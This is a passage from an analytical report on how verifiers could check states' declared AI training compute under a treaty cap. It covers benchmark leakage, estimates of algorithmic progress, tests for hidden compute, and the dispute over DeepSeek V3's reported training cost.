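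For most models, these omissions are small compared with the tenfold errors of score-based estimates. They matter more when the declaration and the reference data define training compute differently. For example, Epoch AI's estimates leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. A state that declares this compute will look less efficient than it is, and the larger total can partly hide a training run whose compute it understated.

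A state could exploit a bigger loophole by using inference-time compute to produce training data. Ruiloba Portilla describes a worry raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, that a developer could let a model think at length, train a new model of similar size on the results, and repeat the process with the new model. Most of the compute would go into generating the data, so a verifier who counts only training would see a series of small runs with surprisingly good results. Such data is getting much cheaper to produce, since the cost of running a model through the Artificial Analysis index at a given score has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year. Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether any laboratory trains models this way.

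To detect the effect of post-training, a verifier can test skills that the developer had little reason or ability to train. Epoch AI found that reasoning models barely improved on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Both skills are harder to grade automatically than mathematics or have attracted less effort. If a model scores higher than its training compute would predict in mathematics and code but not on such tasks, that suggests post-training, because a larger main run should improve most skills together. This method is imperfect because around 90 percent of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked improved at least a little with reasoning. These included a test of creative, open-ended answers on which several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, which had probably used more training compute.

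Factual recall is also useful because a model without web access can't work out an obscure date by thinking for longer. The fact has to be in its weights already. In a comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 and scored four points higher on the general index, but its accuracy on factual questions rose only from 65.4 to 67.2 percent. It also guessed more often, attempting 73 percent of the questions it failed to get right, compared with 64 percent for Fable 5. Some of the small gain may therefore be luck, so a verifier needs to correct for guessing.

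The third objection is that tools such as web search and coding environments add capability without any training. This again biases the compute estimate upwards, and the verifier can expose the bias by running the model without the tools.

### Practice on the test

Developers can fit a model to a benchmark without meaning to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that they try many methods and keep the ones that raise scores on popular benchmarks, so over time the methods come to suit those tests. The scores then overstate general ability, and the compute estimate comes out too high. The choice of benchmark can completely change the verdict on a model, as it did for Kimi K3.

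Leakage, in which test questions get into the training data, can raise scores more directly. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured this effect by fine-tuning a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways and testing each version on six benchmarks. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5 percent. The version trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six benchmarks, fewer than 14,000 examples in total, averaged 53.3 percent. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2 percent but scored lower than the version with leaked questions on GPQA Diamond and one of the mathematics tests.

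An 11-point gain from the leak would look like a four- to eightfold increase in training compute if scores on these benchmarks rise with compute about as fast as those on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, which gain 12 to 17 points per tenfold increase. The size of the effect is hard to predict, though, since the leak made no difference on AMC23, a mathematics competition.

The usual check for leaked test questions is to reword them and see whether the score drops. Studies reviewed in *Test of Time* (2025) consistently found such drops, but a drop alone doesn't prove leakage. *CleanScore* (2026) reports that rewording questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, produced a gap of about 0.21 in models that had never seen them. The verifier therefore has to subtract the drop that clean models show. After a correction of this kind, the gap was 0.187 for models fine-tuned on the test set and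 about zero for models trained only on the legitimate practice questions.

Rewording test questions can also fail to detect leakage. *CleanScore* cites earlier work in which a model with 13 billion parameters trained on rephrased or translated test questions and matched far larger models. Because such a model has learned the answers in several wordings, another rewording may not lower its score. It would then pass the check while appearing to have been trained with many times its real compute.

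New questions are safer, particularly hard ones that the developer has never seen. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private questions and dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models were scoring too close to full marks. But a developer can still train heavily on the same kind of task. *Benchmark Contamination* distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and finds that a private test set addresses only one of them.

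If a state publishes the base model, meaning the model before post-training, the verifier can avoid most of these problems. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) compares base models by how well they predict newly published text. If a model gives the actual next token a probability p, encoding that token takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of one half and 3 bits at one eighth. The sum over all tokens is the size to which the model could compress the text, and a lower sum means better prediction. The text is too recent to have leaked into the training data, the model generates no reasoning before it predicts, and reinforcement learning hasn't happened yet. Prediction error is also the quantity that scaling laws tie to compute most directly. The verifier still can't tell from this test whether a lower sum came from a larger run, better data or a better algorithm, and a state can prevent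 the test by publishing only the finished model.

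## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

A state that releases a strong model but declares a small training run can always claim that it trained a year after its rivals, using better methods and data. To judge that claim, a verifier has to know how much the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. Published estimates range from less than twofold to about 60-fold.

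Researchers measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow for the old method to match the new one. If a developer needs 4 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score with last year's methods and 10^24 with this year's, the gain is 4. A run's effective compute is its real compute multiplied by the gain, so the newer run's effective compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A verifier who compares a new model with older ones is estimating its effective compute, but the declaration gives real compute, so the verifier has to divide the estimate by the gain before comparing it with the declaration.

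### Leaders and followers

Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved capability falls. Anyone with models' release dates, scores and compute figures can measure it. Frontier progress, meaning how much the best models improve through better methods alone, is harder to measure. It depends on how well old methods would have performed with today's compute. Nobody has done those training runs, so researchers extrapolate from smaller ones.

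The two rates can differ a lot because a follower has advantages that don't help the leader go further. It can train on the outputs of the leader's model, copy what the leader has published, and assume that the goal is reachable.

A verifier will usually be judging a follower. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Over seven months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.9 if the annual rate is threefold, and by a factor of 11 if it is 60-fold. A verifier who applied a frontier rate to followers would ignore the advantages of coming second and wrongly suspect too many of them. Followers also have strong reasons to economize on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic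 spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

### Estimates from published models

The usual historical figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating prediction error to model size, amount of data and date. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to the summary in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two- to sixfold.

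The figure covers only the main training run, so it leaves out the gains from reasoning training. It also assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, conceded in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI that this is clearly false. Ho also cites a critique by Parker Whitfill, who argues that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

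In a later study, Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods raised the line relating capability to compute by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by the line's slope, k, gives an annual fall in the compute needed of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold. Because k is so uncertain, the possible range runs from onefold (no fall) to 50-fold. The slope from the Llama 2 family gives fourfold, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Including distilled models lowered the central estimate only slightly, to fivefold.

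They also tried two simpler methods. A regression of capability on compute and date gave a 20-fold fall a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. The second method tracked the smallest compute used in each narrow band of capability, the measure closest to what a verifier of followers wants. Its results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. All these estimates use the same collection of models, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

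Mertens and colleagues report that improvements shared by all developers made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last periods of their data. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so this is roughly a 3.5-fold gain a year. The smallest compute with which any major developer reached 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell faster, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. This 50-fold drop took at most 26 months, so the rate was at least sixfold a year. This rate is higher because the model that reaches a given score with the least compute benefits from shared progress, its developer's own techniques, and whatever went unusually well in its training run.

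With small developers included, the compute needed fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. Including more developers tends to produce more extreme records. Some of these reflect real ingenuity, but others may come from a wrong compute figure or a model tuned to the test.

### The case for 60-fold

Aaron Scher was the first author of the draft treaty, which assumed a threefold annual fall. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher abandoned that figure. Scher took compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks. For each index score from 5 upwards in steps of 5, Scher found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a straight line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives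 the annual fall for that score.

The slopes varied widely, with compute falling ninefold a year for a score of 20, 17-fold for 30, and 30,000-fold for 45. Each line that counted towards the average was fitted to only three to eight models. Scher gave each score a subjective weight and averaged the logarithms, which yields 57-fold, rounded to 60. The median is 16-fold. Dropping the score of 45 would cut the weighted mean to about 25-fold, so the 60-fold figure depends heavily on one line. Scher's forecast for the following year was lower, at 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

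Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, though it was trained with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, one eleventh as much compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 46-fold in a year. Part of the newer model's lead comes from longer reasoning, since it wrote about seven times as many tokens on the index. But the two base models, before any reasoning training, were very close in ability, so most of the elevenfold saving seems to have come from the main training run.

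In the comments on Scher's post, one critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result. Both are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and inefficient models are easy to improve on quickly. The critic suggested separate rates for catching up with such models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim that they were the main cause, but noted that the mean had moved quite far for so small a change.

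The critic also objected that a method can't be reliable if its results range from almost no progress to 19,000-fold, depending on the score and the data. Scher accepted that nobody should trust the exact number but replied that even most of the low results were above threefold. That seems fair, but the method has a built-in bias. It selects the model with the least compute at each step, so it favors models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of the analysis gave 200-fold because of a couple of wrong entries in the database.

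Other objections are that later models are more likely to have had practice on the benchmarks and to use more tokens for reasoning, so some of the apparent saving in training compute isn't real. Scher agreed that practice on the benchmarks was a real limitation, but argued that the extra reasoning matters less because running a model usually costs little compared with the budgets of many people who might misuse it. That may be right for someone worried about catastrophic misuse, but a verifier inferring training compute still has to correct for the extra tokens.

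Scher and the critic disagreed less than their argument suggested. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23, a 20-fold fall. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall. We can't use the current index to tell whose prediction was closer, because Artificial Analysis has since made it so much harder that Claude Fable 5.2 scores only 65.

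### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates use a single number for the gain from a better method, whatever the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. They define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs C / f(C) compute to match what the old one achieves with C.

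Most innovations helped modestly, and equally at every scale tested. Newer activation functions, position encodings, normalization and optimizers each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gives a predicted total of 21.7-fold over the oldest design, but a model with all of the innovations achieved only 7.9-fold.

Two changes saved proportionally more compute in larger runs. The first was the move from LSTMs, the networks commonly used for language before 2017, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and one twenty-ninth to reach a better level, which takes larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets of about 10^22 FLOP. The second change was a correction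 to how developers divided compute between model size and data, which added a 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of a total gain of 3,360-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale. For small runs, the total gain over the same period was less than 100-fold.

So larger compute budgets may explain part of what looks like steady invention. Suppose the gain over an LSTM, f(C), grows in proportion to C^0.35. If developers increase compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate, the gain grows by 4.1^0.35, or about 1.6-fold a year, even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues find that modern mixture-of-experts models improve by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so their annual improvement is zero. An annual rate is therefore hard to interpret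 without the compute scale and reference method used to measure it.

If the largest efficiency gains only appear in bigger runs, rates measured on developers whose budgets keep growing will overstate what a state can achieve while keeping its runs below 10^24 FLOP. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers who can't scale up may look for methods that suit small runs. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent.

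The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results must be extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 budgets. The experiments also leave out post-training and don't test changes in data, which may account for much of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired typical public model recipes with typical public text collections from various years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, better data made compute 12 times as effective, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as effective. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han expect this to be lower than other estimates because their models were small, their tests were easy, and some innovations only help at scale.

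Low rates from controlled experiments and high rates from real followers are therefore compatible. The experiments isolate particular improvements, while a real follower also gains from post-training, synthetic data and access to stronger models. A verifier should expect real followers to improve faster than the experiments suggest, but neither kind of study shows how much faster an honest state would improve under a treaty's restrictions.

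### One declaration under eight estimates

Suppose a leading developer first reaches some capability with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A year later, a state matches it and declares 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The table shows how much compute the verifier would expect a follower to need under each estimate. The figure for Anson Ho is the best guess in the February newsletter and covers all training compute, including post-training.

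| Estimate | Basis | Annual fall | Expected compute (FLOP) | Expected ÷ declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Controlled training of small models | 1.57× | 3.8 × 10^25 | 13 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Models from 2012 to 2023, main training run only | 2.7× | 2.2 × 10^25 | 7.4 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | 3.5× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Rise of the capability line | 6× | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 |
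| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | Personal judgment | 10× | 6 × 10^24 | 2 |
| Scher, median | Least compute used for each score | 16× | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Capability against compute and date | 20× | 3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Scher, weighted mean | Least compute used for each score | 60× | 1 × 10^24 | 0.3 |

With the 2.7-fold rate, the state seems to have used 7.4 times the compute it declared. Even with accurate declarations, this ratio would vary by a factor of about 4.3 (one standard deviation, from the spread that Mertens and colleagues measured), so roughly one accurately declared model in 12 would look at least this capable for its compute. A verifier that had put the probability of a 7.4-fold understatement at 10 percent should raise it to about 22 percent. With the 20-fold rate from the regression, the same model is exactly average for its declared compute, and the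 probability should instead fall to about 4 percent.

Scher's rates need more care because they describe the model that used the least compute at each capability level. A typical honest developer reaching the same level later would need more than the 10^24 FLOP in the last row, so a declaration of three times that amount is ordinary. The verifier should also look at the model that first reached that level. If its developer wasted compute, as xAI may have done with Grok 4, part of the 20-fold reduction comes from removing that waste.

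Uncertainty about the rate also increases the margin a verifier needs before making an accusation. Anson Ho's 80 percent interval for the annual fall runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 50. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, combining this interval with the ordinary variation between models raises one standard deviation from a factor of 4.3 to 6.8. A verifier who wants no more than one false alarm in 1,000 would then need an apparent excess of about 380-fold instead of 90-fold. The threshold drops to about 130-fold if the reference model is six months older than the suspect one, so recent reference models are more useful to a verifier than a long historical series.

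Some of the models that set the catch-up trend come from the developers a verifier might suspect. One is DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for which outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens. If such developers understated their training, the measured rate at which required compute falls is too high, and later understatements will look normal when judged against it.

### The rate in 2026, and whether AI is raising it

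Estimates from 2026 vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites reductions in compute of threefold to 60-fold a year. At the low end, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would be achievable with a legal run of 10^24 FLOP after about four years. At the high end, it would take 13 or 14 months. After that, a state could have the capability without breaking the cap.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three older figures that seem to agree, which are the halving time of about eight months, a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold yearly figure from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The threefold figure is about the cost of running models, so a verifier can learn little from it about training. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, of which about threefold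 remained after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition.

Recent growth at the frontier gives a rough check on Ho and colleagues' main estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that Epoch's capability index has recently risen 14 points a year, or about 0.58 of Ho and colleagues' units. At k = 0.168, fivefold growth in compute accounts for 0.27 units. The remaining 0.31 corresponds to a gain of about sixfold a year from better methods, the same as their main estimate. However, Anson Ho observed in February that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If compute had not grown at all, the same rise would imply a gain of about 32-fold a year from better methods.

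AI systems now do part of the research that produces these gains, which could make the required compute fall faster. The direct evidence so far is about researchers' output. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later. More code does not necessarily make training more efficient. Patel and Han relay a suggestion that progress in selecting training data could speed up a lot, because an automated researcher can train on different versions of the data and keep the best. In Tadepalli's simulations, feedback from AI improving AI research sustained an acceleration without extra chips or people 49 percent of the time. The current rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty.

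A verifier who relied on last year's rate could miss such a change. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting one. The method usually detected a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that had none. In the real data, it detected that progress had nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models and too early for AI research agents to be a likely cause.

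## How can a better algorithm be told apart from hidden compute?

A rate of progress describes what developers achieve on average. A state that does much better may have found a better method or used undeclared compute, and either could produce the same score. In the line C = k ln F + b, capability, C, depends on training compute, F, and on the quality of methods and data, b. The verifier can measure C and estimate k from other developers' models, but that leaves one equation with two unknowns, F and b.

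Suppose a state used m times the compute it declared. Then

C = k ln(m × declared F) + b = k ln(declared F) + (b + k ln m)

so the hidden compute looks exactly like a rise in b of k ln m. At k = 0.168, a tenfold understatement looks like a rise of 0.39 units, which is what better methods add in about 16 months by Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Testing more of the state's models doesn't help if it understated all of them by the same factor, because the line through them moves up without changing its slope. The verifier needs some other observation that depends on the method but not on the compute, or the reverse.

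### Repeating the recipe

If the state publishes its recipe, outsiders can train one small model with it and another in the usual way, then compare how much compute each needs. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) did this for optimizers, the rules that turn measured errors into changes to a model's parameters. Inventors of new optimizers had typically claimed that their methods trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Wen and colleagues carefully tuned AdamW and ten rivals and compared them on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best rivals were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Many of the bigger claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, adjusting a single setting made AdamW up to twice as fast.

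A twofold saving is too small to matter when models ordinarily vary by a factor of four, but the same procedure could be used to check a claimed tenfold saving. Careful replications can still disagree. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the optimizers AdEMAMix and MARS far outperformed the others on a 720-million-parameter model, whereas Wen and colleagues found that Muon and similar methods were better. They attribute most of the disagreement to tuning and to how much text each group processed between updates. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends testing every method across a grid of model sizes and amounts of data per parameter, because short runs can mislead even when the small model has the right design.

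The size of the test matters even more for methods whose gains grow with scale. The corrected division of compute between model size and data, which Gundlach and colleagues studied, makes almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP. At frontier scale it reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten or more, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. A verifier who tested it at 10^20 FLOP would have found almost no gain and might have accused an honest developer of hiding compute. An advantage that fades with scale in one kind of model may also persist in another. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in image-generating models, Muon's advantage per training step persisted from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, although each step took longer.

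Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, reports that the team began with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, ran into limitations, and moved to models of up to 671 billion. It advises anyone checking the method to use large models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys outsiders' attempts to repeat the recipe. But repeating the reinforcement learning doesn't test the declared compute of the main run, which Wen and colleagues say made up over 95 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training cost.

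Under a cap as low as the draft treaty's, a verifier could repeat the whole run instead of extrapolating. With 1,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about a month. The state would have to hand over its training data as well as its code. There is no documented case of anyone checking a compute declaration this way.

### Whether rivals get the same gain

Other developers can test a method at full scale by adopting it. If the method explains the state's result, they should gain about as much from it as the state did. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of the Muon optimizer, so at least one large developer thought it worth using, but outsiders can't tell from that choice how much compute Muon saved. No one seems to have published a measurement of what one frontier developer gained by adopting another's method.

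In the best-documented case, a small one, the gain from a training method did not transfer to other models. Researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. The method alone therefore couldn't explain Qwen's gain.

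Leaked questions may be part of the explanation. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8 percent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports that the official chat format had lowered the Qwen model's starting score, so much of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the format. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because another group found gains from random rewards in other model families too.

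Such a failure tells a verifier that the published method alone doesn't explain the result. Hidden compute could explain the rest, but so could leaked test questions, better data or a base model that happens to suit the method. A state that has found a valuable method also has ordinary commercial and military reasons not to let its rivals try it.

### What the model knows

Some abilities benefit less from better methods than others do. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that models can learn to reason more economically but have to store each unrelated fact separately. Earlier experiments put the storage capacity of language models at about two to four bits per parameter, so the number of obscure facts a model can recall sets a lower limit on its size. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, asking for example when a little-known museum opened, and put them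 to 93 open-weight models of known size. The fitted line was

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + constant

where N is the total number of parameters, so a model ten times as large answers about 16 percentage points more of the questions correctly. Size explained 91 percent of the variation in accuracy.

For models of a given size, recall did not change detectably between September 2023 and June 2026. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about two points a month at fixed size. A verifier can therefore estimate a model's size from its recall without knowing the rate of algorithmic progress. If a model reasons unusually well but recalls no more than expected for its declared size, a better method or more post-training is a likely explanation. If its recall is also higher than expected, the model may be larger than declared.

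Controlled experiments support treating the two abilities separately. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of many sizes on fixed compute budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For factual questions, the best use of a budget was a larger model trained on less text, while for code it was a smaller model trained on more. Increasing the share of code in the training data also improved prediction on code tests by more than moving up to the next compute budget did, so an uneven profile may just reflect what the developer chose to train on.

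The recall test can only detect large overruns, because its 90 percent interval is a factor of 3.2 in each direction. A developer that splits extra compute evenly between model size and data, as the usual scaling laws recommend, would use ten times the compute to train a model with about 3.2 times the parameters, which is right at the edge of the interval. If the state used the hidden compute to train on more text, or for reinforcement learning, the model would be no larger than declared. In mixture-of-experts models, recall follows total parameters more closely than active ones, but only active parameters count towards training compute. The test can also raise false suspicion. Li's method estimated Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size.

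If the weights are public, the verifier can count the parameters directly, so this test is mainly for models behind an interface, where the developer can influence the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, largely because it declined to answer far more often. On Li's line, that drop corresponds to a 22-fold reduction in estimated size. A state could make its model look smaller by training it to say it doesn't know, or larger by giving it a hidden search tool.

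The first version of the method also depended heavily on how Li scored wrong answers, as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) showed in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. Li, posting as bojieli, then reported estimates of 9 trillion to 163 trillion parameters for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the scoring and the questions, and conceded that "no single point estimate is honest." The revised version uses simpler scoring and omits Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody appears to have used the method to expose a false declaration.

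### The developer's earlier models

The verifier can compare a new model with its developer's record, because a developer that has always got twice as much out of its compute as others will probably do so again. The record is of limited help, though, because in Mertens and colleagues' data the developer's identity explained only about 14 percent of the variation in scores across all models, far less than was left unexplained.

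A record also can't reveal a developer that always understates its compute, because the analysis would treat the missing compute as skill. A company that always declared one sixtieth of its compute would appear to have the same 60-fold advantage that Mertens and colleagues estimate for Microsoft. Microsoft's advantage probably comes partly from synthetic data like that used for phi-4, and the compute used to generate such data is also missing from the count.

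Earlier models are more useful when a state says that its new model is only a fine-tuned version of one it has already declared. Li compared pairs of models on obscure questions that both got wrong. Independently trained models almost never gave the same wrong answer, while models that shared weights did so 30 to 55 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 agreed on eight of nine such errors, and Anthropic had described 4.1 as a post-training update. From GPT-5 through GPT-5.4, each version shared fewer than 10 percent of its predecessor's errors, which suggests new main runs. If a state's supposedly fine-tuned model shared so few errors with the original, the verifier could reasonably ask about an undeclared run. But this would be a weak basis for an accusation, because the comparisons rest on as few as seven questions, and extensive changes to an old base model could also leave few shared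 errors.

### Price and speed

A model with more active parameters is slower and more expensive to run on the same chips. If a state declares a small model but its service is slow and expensive, the real model may be larger than declared. Li puts the uncertainty of estimates of model size made this way at a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know which chips the service uses, how many requests it handles at once or how precisely it stores the weights.

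A state can also subsidize the price and add chips to speed up the service. Even an exact parameter count would leave the number of training tokens unknown, and a model costs the same to run whether it was trained on one trillion tokens or ten. Combining price and speed measurements with tests of factual recall might help, since running costs depend mainly on active parameters, while factual recall depends mainly on total parameters. There is no documented case of anyone using price or speed to catch a false compute declaration.

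### When progress suddenly speeds up

A verifier could watch for a change in the trend across models, rather than examine one model, using the detection method that Ho and colleagues tried on simulated data. They simulated several years of models whose capability rose steadily and then began to rise faster. From the simulated scores alone, they estimated each model's capability, then fitted two straight lines to the estimates that met at a breakpoint. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by a set factor.

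Detecting a doubling within two to three months required fairly clean data, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long. The false-alarm rate averaged 38 percent and ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the period observed. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for flagging cases to investigate further.

Even if the method caught every real doubling, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times (1 / 0.38) as likely with a doubling as without one. A verifier who had put the probability of a doubling at 10 percent should raise it to about 23 percent after an alarm. That is the probability that progress sped up for any reason, and hidden compute is only one possible cause.

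In the real data, the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year in the spring of 2024. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. Reasoning models, which took the lead that autumn, are the likely cause, although the fitted break came about five months before the first of them.

A verifier who assumed that methods were still improving at their old pace would have attributed this speed-up to extra compute. At k = 0.168, the extra 0.34 units a year correspond to an unexplained 7.4-fold increase in compute after one year and a 55-fold increase after two. Yet o1 probably needed less than 10 percent more training compute than GPT-4o. So the largest jump in the record would have looked like a major violation even if every developer had declared its compute honestly.

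The method is also poorly suited to monitoring a single state. The simulations assumed dozens of new models a year, and few states release that many. If a state always used ten times its declared compute, its models' capability would jump once and then improve at the normal pace.

### Can a large gain stay secret?

When these tests are inconclusive, the verifier has to judge how likely it is that a state has a powerful method nobody else knows. One reason to doubt it, from Forethought, is that if most large gains grow with compute, they become easier to find as developers scale up, because even a clumsy version beats a well-tuned older method. A badly built Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as the networks it replaced instead of 1,000 times, and researchers would still notice. The shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured also suggests that good methods spread. On this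 view, a huge unexplained gain probably comes from hidden compute.

Leading laboratories no longer publish how they train their best models and often don't disclose the models' size, so secret methods could explain an unexpectedly capable model. Mertens and colleagues conclude that part of algorithmic progress is proprietary and that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. Among the smallest models to reach a modest score, companies' own techniques contributed about as much as shared progress did.

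The history of reasoning models partly supports both views. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024 without publishing the recipe, and DeepSeek published its own the following January. For about four months, a gain worth roughly tenfold in compute was largely a trade secret. A verifier should expect this to happen again and shouldn't treat a new tenfold gain as a violation just because nobody can explain it yet. If other well-funded laboratories still can't reproduce the gain after a year or two, hidden compute becomes a more plausible explanation.

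But an agreement would weaken that inference. Forethought's argument depends on developers continuing to scale up, which a compute cap would prevent. The draft treaty's restrictions on algorithmic research would also leave fewer outsiders looking for the method, so an honest state's discovery could remain unexplained for much longer.

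## Did DeepSeek understate the compute behind V3 and R1?

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model and reported using unusually little compute to train it. No agreement required DeepSeek to declare anything, but the dispute that followed is the closest real example so far of a surprising capability leading to accusations of hidden compute. Outsiders who checked the reported figure found it plausible but couldn't confirm it, because it depends on numbers that only DeepSeek's records could prove. Nobody seems to have published evidence that it was false.

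### What DeepSeek declared

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, or 180,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek multiplied its total chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get a cost of $5.576 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, but it published the corresponding figures for R1 only in a later version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

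| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3, total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, producing examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
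| **R1, total on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

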